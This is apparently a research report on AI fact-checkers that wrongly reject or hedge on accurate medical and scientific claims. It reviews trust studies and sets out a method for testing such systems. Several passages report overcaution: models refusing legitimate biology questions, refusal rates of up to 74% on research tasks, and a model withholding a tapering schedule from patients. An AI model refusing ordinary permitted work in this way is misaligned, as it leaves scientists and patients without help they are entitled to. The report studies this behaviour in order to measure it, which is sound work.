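Among the roughly 42,000 people with individual ratings available, 59% leaned towards doubting true news and 35% towards believing false news. People were more sceptical when a headline came with a picture or favoured the other political side. Pfänder and Altay found no significant difference in scepticism between politics, COVID-19 and other topics, which included health and science. This makes it somewhat more likely that results about political headlines also apply to medical claims, though the finding concerns readers' judgements before they see any flag.

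The choice of headlines matters more. Most of the pooled studies used false headlines that fact-checkers had already debunked. Three studies, with 10,170 American participants in total, instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them, and found that people were too credulous. The argument that there is more to gain from raising belief in true news is therefore less certain for everyday news than for the usual test headlines.

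Confirming true claims can help when readers doubt them. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, the human fact-checks raised belief in true headlines by 15.6 points. ChatGPT's three correct confirmations made people 11 points more willing to share those headlines, but did not significantly change belief. In He and colleagues' experiments, correctly confirming a true claim raised trust more than correctly labeling a claim false lowered it.

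Wack and Warren cite experiments in which confirmation strengthened belief, and another, run in four countries, in which people were more willing to engage with fact-checks framed as confirmations than with those framed as refutations. There is still little research on confirmations. A 2020 meta-analysis of fact-checking planned to include favourable verdicts but left them out because there were too few studies.

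### The tainted truth effect

A mistaken warning can also make people doubt accurate information they have seen for themselves. Psychologists who study eyewitness testimony call this the tainted truth effect. *Fake Claims of Fake News* (Freeze, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2020) tested it on political news with 434 American participants.

Participants watched a four-minute video of three speeches in Congress. They then read a news article about the speeches, which was either accurate, too vague to contain the details they would be tested on, or wrong about 11 of 20 facts. Half the participants then saw a warning that some of the information in the article was inaccurate. Finally, everyone took a test on the speeches in the video.

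People who read the vague article without a warning answered 59% of the questions correctly, compared with about 75% for those who read the accurate article. When a false warning followed the accurate article, scores fell by 8.4 points on one set of nine questions and by 4.9 points on the other 11. Only the larger drop was statistically significant, so the evidence for an effect on memory is modest. Even after the false warning, readers of the accurate article did better than readers of the vague one.

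The false warning also made people less sure of what they had seen. They chose "none of the answers are correct" for 15% of the questions, up from about 7%. An expert's patient might respond similarly to a wrong flag, giving up a correct answer without adopting a false one.

The warning reduced the article's credibility whether it was accurate or not. The vague article's credibility fell by 0.59 points on a five-point scale. The video's credibility did not change, so the warning harmed only the source it criticised. A wrong flag on a doctor's post could similarly make readers trust the doctor less and doubt the flagged claim.

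The warning came from the researchers, named no specific error, and followed an article on politics. An AI fact-check that disputes one sentence and explains why might do less to reduce readers' trust in the rest of the article. But when the disputed sentence is true, the fact-check also gives readers an argument against it, and a confident but mistaken explanation could be more persuasive than a bare warning.

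### Doubt that spreads to other claims

Even correct warnings can make people doubt accurate claims that nobody has flagged. Emma Hoes of the University of Zurich and colleagues (*Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Skepticism*, 2024) tested this with 2,008 participants in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. Participants in six groups each saw two Facebook-style posts containing fact-checks, tips on judging news, or news coverage of misinformation. A seventh group was the control. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones on a four-point scale.

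In the United States, fact-checks that named the politician behind a false claim lowered ratings of false statements by 0.35 points and ratings of true statements by 0.11 points. Both kinds of fact-check that Hoes and colleagues tested improved Americans' discernment. But true claims are far more common than false ones. In a feed of 100 claims, five of them false, drops of these sizes would reduce belief in the false claims by a total of 1.8 points and belief in the true claims by a total of 10 points.

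That calculation assumes the effect applies equally to every claim in the feed, but the results were less consistent. In the United States, fact-checks significantly increased doubt about true statements when they focused on the politician, but not when they focused on the claim. In Poland, the pattern was reversed. None of the posts had a significant effect in Hong Kong. When the researchers surveyed the American participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared, including the benefits. Lasting harm would require repeated exposure, which is possible for someone who sees flags every day.

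The wording of a warning may also matter. PoliSciData summarises an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading articles lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. By contrast, Wack and Warren cite research in which labelling some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. A platform that flags individual posts might therefore cause less general doubt than one that puts a standing caution above every health post, but it could also make the false posts it misses more believable.

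Some researchers argue that fighting misinformation does not necessarily breed distrust. Their evidence comes from "prebunking", which uses games or short videos to teach people how manipulation works before they encounter it. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that people became better at telling reliable from unreliable news without becoming more inclined to reject news in general. An early re-analysis of eight studies had suggested that such training mainly made people more suspicious. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford describes the larger analysis as a direct rebuttal.

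The training result is good evidence that an intervention can improve discernment without adding doubt, but it may not hold for flags, because training teaches a skill while a flag gives a verdict on one claim. In *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) presented early work on a pooled analysis that also covered labels and media-literacy lessons. They concluded that it was not yet clear whether such measures improve people's judgement or just make them more sceptical. Researchers also disagree about how well corrections work on false science claims. Butler and colleagues argue in a critique of a meta-analysis that corrections are effective, and Chan and Albarracin (2025) responded to the critique in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

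The AI experiments don't show whether a chatbot's wrong flags make people doubt accurate claims it hasn't flagged. In DeVerna and colleagues' main comparison and both of He and colleagues' experiments, participants got a verdict on every headline they rated. To test this, researchers would need to show people some flagged claims and then ask them about accurate claims with no flag.

### Trust in the system that issued the flag

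Warren and colleagues measured trust in the chatbot before and after telling participants whether its answer was right. On a five-point scale, trust rose by 0.45 points after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 points, about three times as much, after a wrong one. Someone who discovers that an AI system wrongly rejected a doctor's advice might react similarly, although the chatbot's mistakes in this experiment were wrong answers to a question, not wrong flags.

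In separate interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues found that people generally regarded low confidence in a correct answer as confusing but acceptable, and high confidence in a wrong answer as a serious failure. Eight people are a very small sample, but if other users feel the same way, hedging damages a product's reputation less than confident errors do, which gives developers an incentive to hedge too much. The harm would fall on readers who doubt correct answers as a result.

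People may also keep trusting a system after it has made a mistake. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of survey participants said that their experiences with hallucinations (false statements made up by a model) had not changed their trust in language models. Another 20% reported a minor loss of trust and 31% a significant one. These are self-reports, and people may react differently when a model rejects a true claim than when it invents a false one.

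All of these reactions depend on the reader finding out about the error. Warren and colleagues showed the correct answer on the next screen, after which the confidence cues no longer had a significant effect on trust. A patient who drops a correct belief because of a wrong flag may never learn that the flag was wrong, and would then have no reason to trust the system less next time.

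## What is known about experts' trust

Researchers do not appear to have tested directly whether clinicians or scientists trust or use an AI system less after it wrongly rejects something they know to be correct. Several recent trials gave doctors wrong AI advice, and several surveys asked experts how much they trust AI, but none of them separates false rejections from other mistakes. This gap may reflect what auditors look for. According to *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, independent audits of medical models have concentrated on models that are too permissive.

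Related evidence indicates that clinicians learn to ignore warnings that are usually wrong, but also that they quite often abandon a correct judgement when an AI disagrees with it.

### Clinicians who watched an AI make mistakes

The closest thing to direct evidence is a small experiment reported in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026). The researchers showed 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short fictional cases, each with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one and rated their trust in it on a seven-point scale. They then learned whether the AI had been right.

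In one group, trust fell by about 0.06 points per case, or 1.1 points over the whole series. Trust did not fall in the other group, which saw different cases with a 45-second time limit. When the AI gave correct advice on the 17th case, 53 of the 68 participants accepted it despite the AI's earlier errors.

Participants also accepted half of the wrong recommendations. Choudhury and colleagues did not ask for participants' own diagnoses, so the results do not show how often the AI contradicted a correct judgement. The study's AI was also wrong in more than half of cases, so it represents current systems poorly.

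*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites two that found sharper reactions, in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make errors, even though its performance stayed within the expected range. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), doctors with low trust in an AI rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% for other doctors. But doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower, so some loss of trust may be healthy.

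Surveys are less informative because most ask about AI as a whole. In *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, 82% of 201 physicians in Saudi Arabia said they trusted AI recommendations at least partly. Wilkins, writing for Futurism, reports that scientists in a 2025 survey by the publisher Wiley trusted AI less than those surveyed a year earlier. He highlights concern about invented information.

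*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academics. On average, they followed up on about a third of their requests, for example to clarify, check or revise an answer. About 45% of the 251 scientists surveyed said the time they spent checking or correcting answers limited AI's value (许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*). Those corrections could have involved invented references rather than accurate claims that the AI wrongly rejected. The sample would also miss any scientist who had already stopped using ChatGPT.

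### Why an expert may react more strongly

A paediatric pharmacist who reads that chlorphenamine is unproven for infants can tell that this is wrong, but a parent cannot easily do so. Experiments on non-experts suggest that this difference matters for trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently right chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one only 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people did not learn to discount the consistently wrong chatbot.

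An expert judging a familiar claim already knows the correct answer, so they may adjust their trust without feedback. Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth gave the chatbot an advantage only when participants were already very confident. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, the gap in trust between correct and wrong recommendations was 0.7 points wider among participants with more than ten years' experience. This exploratory result came from a small sample, but it fits the idea that experts notice more of the AI's mistakes.

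Experts may also see a higher proportion of wrong flags, because fewer of the claims they check are false. If half the claims are false, as may be the case for posts that the public doubts, 10% of the hypothetical System A's flags are wrong. If only 1% of the claims are false, as may be the case for those from a specialist's colleagues, about 92% of its flags are wrong. The specialist could reasonably conclude that the system is useless, while the public finds it reliable.

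The specialist would be right about the AI system's value for that task. The loss comes if the specialist also stops using the system for tasks it does well, or tells patients to ignore it.

Lay readers may instead lose trust in the expert. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human adviser. When the adviser made a mistake and an AI caught it, participants trusted the adviser less, even though the final schedule was correct, and did not trust the AI more. The adviser's mistake was real, but a patient who believes an AI that wrongly flags a doctor's claim might also trust the doctor less.

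### Drug alerts and forecasting errors

Hospital software that warns about dangerous prescriptions offers an analogy for what happens when most flags are unhelpful. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. It also describes a medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre redesigned the system to issue 75% fewer alerts, and staff accepted it more readily.

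If 92% of alerts are insignificant, clinicians are right to dismiss most of them, so a high override rate does not prove carelessness. But dismissal can become a habit, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians then overlook the alerts that could prevent harm.

Experts' responses also depend on how forceful an alert is. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that, in one hospital, reminders stopped 1% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54%, and mandatory alerts stopped 97%. The hospital used different alert levels for different kinds of problem, so force alone may not explain the gap. Still, the gap suggests that experts would mostly ignore a fact-checker's label if it was mild and wrong, whereas a block would interrupt their work whether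 they believed it or not.

The analogy is imperfect because an insignificant alert is often true. Two drugs may interact, but too weakly to matter for the patient. A doctor might find such an alert tiresome but be more troubled by a system that calls a correct statement false.

Forecasting experiments provide another analogy. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Those who had seen the model make errors were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human, a reaction that became known as algorithm aversion. The participants were not experts in the subject, and the model's errors were inaccurate predictions rather than rejections of something the participants knew.

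People may be more forgiving of chatbots. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Their reliance on the AI tended to start high and fell only when they saw evidence that it was wrong.

### When experts give way

Experts can also believe an AI that wrongly rejects their claims. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer clinical questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physicians dropped their correct answer in 17 of these cases (35%).

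Physicians dropped the correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when no source seemed to support it. The researchers did not randomly assign how convincing the sources were, but the result is worrying for AI fact-checkers, which usually cite evidence. A system that rejected the chlorphenamine claim and linked to the Piriton leaflet would be giving a doctor a source that seemed to support its wrong answer.

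Overall, the AI still raised physicians' accuracy, from 71% to 83%. It led them to correct 110 wrong answers, though they also changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings, in which pathologists switched from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one 12 times, or 0.2%. This rate is low mostly because the AI was seldom wrong. It was wrong in 120 readings, and in 81 of those the pathologist had also been wrong without it. That leaves at most 39 readings in which the pathologist could have given up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. Twelve out of 39 is 31%, close to the figure for the dermatology physicians.

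Experts trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. The physicians diagnosed six cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them received the normal recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three cases. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 85% with the normal recommendations and 73% with the altered ones. The trial does not show how many physicians had reached the correct diagnosis before reading an incorrect recommendation.

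Experience partly protects experts from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, so a tool that made visible mistakes early on might have misled the radiologists less.

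Some groups defer less. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of 223 dermatologists, wrong AI advice lowered accuracy by only 7% and correct advice raised it by only 3%, so the dermatologists seem to have mostly kept to their own opinions.

All these trials concern diagnoses or exam-style answers. Experts might resist a fact-checker more, because it openly calls their claim false, whereas an AI that offers a different diagnosis only implies that the doctor's is wrong.

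### What scientists and doctors report

Scientists' complaints about blocked biology requests became common in 2026, around the time Anthropic launched Fable 5 with its broad biology classifier. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a virologist in Taiwan says the system blocked the answer to a question about whether the acidity inside cells changes during an enterovirus infection. OpenAI invites eligible researchers to apply for looser limits, but the virologist's university had no institutional account to apply through. The virologist wrote that the policy "forces me to switch to other AI services".

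A diabetes researcher in the same thread planned to go back to Claude. On bede.im, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick complain that Claude blocks requests erratically, and they advise scientists to keep a backup model. They found that in one week, Claude Opus refused a basic question about DNA structure but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

These scientists say they have changed or may change which tools they use, but they do not necessarily think less of the models' knowledge. An immunology student on the forum could not use ChatGPT for half of their work but still rated its most expensive version above its rivals. Constantinides and Quick rated the factual accuracy of every answer they received as very high. A refusal may therefore lead an expert to stop using a company's product while still trusting the model's answers, whereas a verdict of "false" on a correct claim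 could easily end both the use and the trust.

LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* provides independent evidence that such blocks are common. It tested 16 AI set-ups on 61 legitimate research tasks and found refusal rates from 7% to 74%. LatchBio also states that refusals reduce trust in AI tools, but it did not measure trust.

People who post complaints are not a representative sample, and other scientists report fewer problems. *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026) reports that the scientist Stephen Turner found Claude Opus 4.7 withheld biological information much more than its predecessor, but the newsletter's writer had no trouble getting its help with research papers. *What do microbiologists think about artificial intelligence (AI)?* (Microbiology Society, 2026) reports that 79% of the 63 microbiologists surveyed in March 2026 were using AI in their research. Those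 who wanted to use it more cited cost, lack of training and institutional rules as barriers. The published summary does not mention refusals, but the survey was small and predates Fable 5's launch.

Testimony from the pandemic is harder to interpret. For *Censorship and Suppression of Covid-19 Heterodoxy*, Shir-Raz and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 doctors and scientists who said that platforms, news organisations or medical institutions had censored them over COVID-19. Many said they were shocked at first and then turned to other channels to spread their views.

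The interviewees had all challenged official positions and chose to tell their stories, so their accounts cannot show how common such experiences were. Other specialists disputed many of the claims that dissenting doctors made about vaccines and treatments, and some of those claims were wrong. A doctor may feel just as unfairly treated when a platform correctly removes a false claim as when it mistakenly removes an accurate one. The interviews are therefore evidence of how experts react when they believe they have been wrongly silenced, but not of whether accurate claims were rejected. People rather than AI systems also made many of the decisions the interviewees describe, as in *The BMJ*'s dispute with Facebook.

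### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could answer the question directly with a randomised trial. They would ask several hundred clinicians or scientists to judge 100 claims in their own field, half of them true, and then show them an AI system's verdicts. The system would wrongly reject ten true claims for one group and wrongly accept ten false ones for the other. It would be right 90% of the time in both groups, so any difference between them would come from the kind of error.

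The researchers would not reveal which verdicts were wrong, because they want to know partly whether experts notice. They would use participants' earlier judgements to tell who had recognised a false rejection and who had deferred to it. For the next month, all participants would have access to the same accurate version of the system, and the researchers would record how often they chose to use it and whether they followed its advice. This would measure lost use directly, instead of relying on what people say about their trust.

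Such a trial would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If 60% of one group and 50% of the other were still using the system after a month, researchers would need nearly 400 experts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Choudhury and colleagues had 68 participants in total. Adding a group whose system refused to discuss ten of the true claims would show whether experts react differently to a refusal than to a verdict of "false".

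## How to design a test that measures the error

A useful test needs accurate claims that experts have settled, false versions to compare them with, and a rule for scoring replies that give no clear verdict. A small team with a few specialists could run one. The team should decide on the scoring rule and how much each kind of error counts before it sees any replies, because both can change which system scores higher.

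### Choose the claims

The team should collect accurate claims from current guidelines and systematic reviews, and keep the passage that supports each one. Most will be routine facts that a good model confirms easily, so the team should add harder ones. Some should be surprising, such as a finding that a once-standard treatment does not work. Some should be recent, and these are easy to find by comparing successive editions of guidelines. Zeng and colleagues found 1,709 revisions this way in 275 guidelines. Others should be easy to misread, like the age limits for chlorphenamine. The team should record each claim's group, because the final calculation depends on it.

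The published guidelines are probably in the models' training data, so a model may confirm a sentence because it matches memorized text. Rewording the claims and keeping the test private both help. The team can also include findings published after the models' training data ends, as Zubeldia and colleagues did with their preprints. It should report results on those findings separately, since a model without web search has no access to them.

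### Write a false version of each claim

A system that answered "true" to everything would never reject an accurate claim. A test can expose such a system by pairing each accurate claim with a false version that differs in one detail. Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, built 890 such pairs from 178 official Brazilian guidelines. For each pair, GPT-5.2 wrote one statement that matched the guideline and another that changed a detail, such as a dose or monitoring interval.

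Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had similar accuracy on these statements, about 79% and 77%, but Claude rejected about 23% of the true statements and Gemini only about 8%. Gemini accepted more of the false statements, about 35% compared with Claude's 22%. The false rejection rates can be calculated from each model's accuracy and its share of "True" answers, which was 63% for Gemini and 49% for Claude. When exactly half the statements are true and every reply gives a verdict, the false rejection rate equals 150% minus the accuracy minus the share of "True" answers. Some of Claude's rejections may have been correct under another country's guidelines, so each claim in the test should name the country or guideline it relies on.

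The simplest way to make a false version of a trial result is to reverse the direction of the effect, as *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) does. The two versions then share the same style, so a model can't use the writing to guess which is true.

A small edit does not always make a claim false. Changing "chlorphenamine can relieve allergy symptoms in children as young as one month" to "as young as one year" leaves it literally true. Changing it to "only from the age of one year" would make it false. Specialists therefore have to check the altered versions as carefully as the originals.

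### Have several specialists label and date both versions

At least three specialists in the relevant field should label each statement separately, without knowing which versions were altered. They label it "true", "false" or "unsettled" and grade the certainty of the evidence. That grade is needed to judge later whether a hedge was warranted.

Expert graders will disagree more than one might expect. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which doctors judged whether a chatbot's reply met a given criterion. The doctors split on 22.5% of them, even though most cases had only two graders. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of a split by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Rewriting unclear claims before the test is worthwhile but won't remove most disagreement, since unclear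 wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

For each claim, publish the share of pairs of specialists who disagree. If $n_T$ of *n* specialists say "true" and $n_F$ say "false", that share is

$$D=\frac{2\,n_T\,n_F}{n(n-1)}$$

With five specialists, a 4–1 split gives a disagreement score of 0.4 and a 3–2 split gives 0.6, but a majority vote would treat both as settled. The headline false rejection rate should use only claims that all the specialists called true, with results for disputed claims reported alongside it. *STABLEVAL* (2026) offers a more elaborate method that carries the disagreement through to each system's score.

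A stable ranking of systems doesn't prove that the labels are sound. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), switching from one group of annotators to another reversed 29.8% of the labels without changing the order of six models. With ten models, the same switch would have changed the order 86% of the time. A false rejection rate can also change while the ranking stays the same.

Each label also needs a date. *Facts Fade Fast* draws 1,535 questions from Cochrane reviews. The answers to 512 of them changed over time, most often from "not enough information" to a definite verdict, so a hedge that was right in 2019 may be unwarranted now. If the team keeps old labels and records when it collected each reply, it can rescore the replies after a guideline changes.

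A test can also ask about the same citation at two dates, one when it was correct and one when it was outdated. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked AI judges about answers that cited a technical standard, changing only the date, once to before a newer standard replaced it and once to after. In a pilot, this exposed a model that objected to almost every citation of an older standard, including those that were correct for the date given. A medical version would ask whether a guideline recommended a drug in 2015, when it did, and again for 2026, when it no longer does.

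### Put the claims to the system

A test should include at least two wordings of the question about each claim and repeat each wording several times. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models the same trial summaries and asked about treatments in positive and negative terms ("Does it work?" and "Does it not work?"). The two replies reached the same conclusion 72.0% of the time, while two replies to an identical question agreed 76.2% of the time. Most of the disagreement was therefore random variation, which a tester without the repeats would have blamed on the wording.

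Repeated runs matter for fact-checking pipelines too. The verifier in Masimov and colleagues' audit found 36–41% of the confirmed errors in a single run and 71–80% in three runs combined.

What users say about themselves can also change the reply. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) describes a patient who has ten days of alprazolam left, cannot get a new prescription and asks how to taper off it safely. Claude Opus refused to give a tapering schedule in all five graded replies, but gave one all five times when a psychiatrist asked about the same situation. Each of the five models with usable results withheld more from patients than from doctors on average. The paired questions also differed in wording and some clinical details, so the gap is not purely an effect of the stated profession.

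Claiming expertise can make a model's answers worse. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), the odds that a model gave in to a false medical claim over several turns were 2.6 times as high for a user presented as a physician as for a layperson. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that self-described experts received fewer key facts about quitting smoking than novices did, though the experts also differed from the novices in occupation and smoking history. A test should run every pair with no stated role, as a patient, and as a specialist, changing only the sentence that states the role.

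The team should test the product that people use, because the effect of a safety block can depend on the product, as it did with Fable 5. It should record the date, model version, settings and whether search was on. Developers can change a deployed system without notice, so it also helps to rerun about 50 of the claims at the end of the test. If those results have shifted by more than expected from the variation between repeats, the system has probably changed and the team should not pool the runs.

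### Score the replies that are neither "true" nor "false"

| Reply to an accurate claim | Score |
|---|---|
| Confirms it with about as much certainty as the specialists | Correct |
| Calls it false | Outright rejection |
| Says the evidence is insufficient, or adds a doubt the specialists don't share | Unwarranted hedge |
| Declines to discuss it, or only advises seeing a doctor | Refusal |
| Is empty or cut off for technical reasons | Technical failure, reported separately |

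A safety block counts as a refusal even if it looks like a software error. If another model takes over, evaluators should score the answer the user receives and note the switch.

Empty replies can reverse a test's result. In Gringras's test, GPT-5.2 returned no text for a third of the doctors' questions and for none of the patients'. Nearly all the empty replies had hit a length limit Gringras set. Counting them as complete refusals made GPT-5.2 appear to withhold more from doctors than from patients. Without them, it withheld more from patients, like the other models.

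Hedges are the hardest replies to score. Two people who coded Grok's answers for Wack and Warren agreed 99% of the time when both saw a clear "true" or "false", but only 84% once "mixed" and "declined" were options. Two people should therefore code every reply that isn't a plain verdict. They also need a written rule, because published rules differ. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) instructs an AI judge to mark a claim as "contradicted" if it hedges something the reference states outright. That is defensible, but the resulting scores don't show whether a system hedges or rejects claims outright.

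### Combine the errors with stated costs

Report the three rates separately first. To compare systems with a single number, set a cost for each kind of error and calculate the average cost per claim:

$$L=(1-b)\,(c_F r_F+c_H r_H+c_S r_S)+b\,(c_A a+c_U u)$$

$r_F$, $r_H$ and $r_S$ are the shares of accurate claims that the system rejects outright, hedges and refuses to discuss, respectively. It accepts a share *a* of the false claims and leaves a share *u* unresolved. Each *c* is the cost of the matching error, and *b* is again the base rate.

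Suppose two invented systems, J and K, produce these results on 500 pairs.

| | System J | System K |
|---|---|---|
| **500 accurate claims** | | |
| Confirmed | 440 | 410 |
| Rejected outright | 40 (8%) | 10 (2%) |
| Hedged | 15 (3%) | 60 (12%) |
| Refused | 5 (1%) | 20 (4%) |
| **500 false claims** | | |
| Rejected | 460 | 425 |
| Accepted | 30 (6%) | 15 (3%) |
| Left unresolved | 10 (2%) | 60 (12%) |

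J fails to confirm 12% of the accurate claims and K fails to confirm 18%, but K calls far fewer of them false. The last two columns give the total harm per 1,000 claims, counting an outright rejection as 1, a refusal as 0.3, and an unresolved falsehood as a fifth of an accepted one. Two experiments on readers' trust by He and colleagues suggest a value of 0.43 or 0.83 for a hedge.

| Cost of a hedge | Cost of an accepted falsehood | False claims in the stream | System J | System K |
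|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 1 | 5% | 94 | **82** |
| 0.83 | 1 | 5% | **106** | 128 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 5% | **135** | 152 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 50% | 374 | **336** |

K is better if readers mostly ignore a hedge, and J is better if they read it as a polite "false". With the costs in the first row, J becomes better once a hedge does more than about 57% of the harm of an outright rejection. Two experiments in the same study fell on opposite sides of that threshold, so a team should publish results for a range of costs.

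Real rankings can also change with the scoring. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents hold back when they should not act. Its standard scoring counts silently doing nothing as a failure. Giving half credit for it barely changed the ranking of 17 models (a rank correlation of 0.96 with the original), but giving full credit changed the ranking noticeably (0.81).

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a simpler scoring rule with one parameter, τ. A correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong answer scores −τ, and an abstention scores zero. The rule suits general question answering, but it gives the same penalty for rejecting a truth as for accepting a falsehood, so it cannot replace the separate rates for these two errors.

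### Use enough claims

If a system wrongly rejects a share *r* of accurate claims, the chance that it rejects none of ten is $(1-r)^{10}$. That chance is still 5% when *r* is about 26%, so a system that accepts all ten could still be rejecting about a quarter of accurate claims. (A two-sided 95% interval, which uses 2.5% instead, extends to 31%.) A test needs 59 accurate claims, with none rejected, to show that the rate is probably below 5%, and about 300 to show that it is probably below 1%.

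To estimate a rate *r* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, a team needs roughly

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,r(1-r)}{m^2}$$

accurate claims. For a rate of 5% and a margin of two percentage points, that is $3.84\times0.0475/0.0004$, or about 460. The false versions don't count towards this number, and neither do repeats. Asking about 46 claims ten times each would measure those 46 claims very precisely and say little about any others.

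A system also tends to get claims from the same guideline right or wrong together. If each guideline supplies five accurate claims and the correlation between their results is 0.1, the team needs 1.4 times as many accurate claims, or about 640. Comparing systems takes even more. Distinguishing a 5% error rate from an 8% one would take over 1,000 accurate claims per system if each system got different claims. Giving both systems the same claims usually reduces the number needed.

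### Reweight the results to match real use

Half the statements in a paired test are false, which is rarely true of the claims a system handles in use. The last two rows of the cost table show the effect of this difference. If an accepted falsehood is weighted ten times as heavily as an outright rejection, K performs better on the test's own mix, but J performs better when 5% of claims are false. The share of flags that are wrong changes even more. In the test, 8% of J's "false" verdicts are mistaken, but about 62% would be mistaken if 5% of claims were false.

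The test also contains more hard claims than real life does. Suppose half its accurate claims are hard, and a system rejects 9% of those and 1% of the routine ones, for an overall rate of 5%. If only a tenth of the accurate claims in real life are hard, the expected rate there is $0.1\times9\%+0.9\times1\%=1.8\%$. Both numbers are worth publishing, because a specialist who mostly asks about new findings will see a rate closer to 9%.

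Masimov and colleagues estimated that about 3% of accepted claims were wrong. Their internist found five errors in 100 claims, but the sample deliberately overrepresented claims that a second model had disputed, and the estimate corrects for this.

### Check the automated judge

Hand-coding thousands of replies is slow, so most teams ask another AI model to do it. That model can misjudge hedged replies, which matter most here. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), Llama-3-8B accepted 95% of correct answers, but only 48% after the researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure". The larger Llama-3-70B fell only from 95% to 92%, and the phrases hardly affected human judges. Both models are old. Simple keyword programs are no safer. One in *ClinicalBench* (2026) failed every answer in two categories, while physicians accepted 80–90% of the same answers, many of which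 were reasonable but hedged.

Newer automated judges are sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. Every automated grader that *JHealthBench-L* (2026) tested was stricter than the physicians' agreed labels. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), the judge rated 61 of 88 conversations "strong", while the human annotators settled on 42. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found that Claude was the harshest of three judges on one set of cases and the most lenient on another, so a correction measured on one task may not work on another.

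A grader can agree closely with human experts. The one in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) matched the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of judgments. Graders do better on easy cases. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), the grader was right 93% of the time when all five human annotators agreed, and 76% when only a plurality did.

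Sometimes a test misses harm because of its scoring instructions. Gringras's main judge model scored 87% of the replies that a more structured evaluation had rated harmful as having no harm from omission. Two physicians who used the judge's instructions agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other, or better, so a stronger model with the same instructions would have missed the same omissions.

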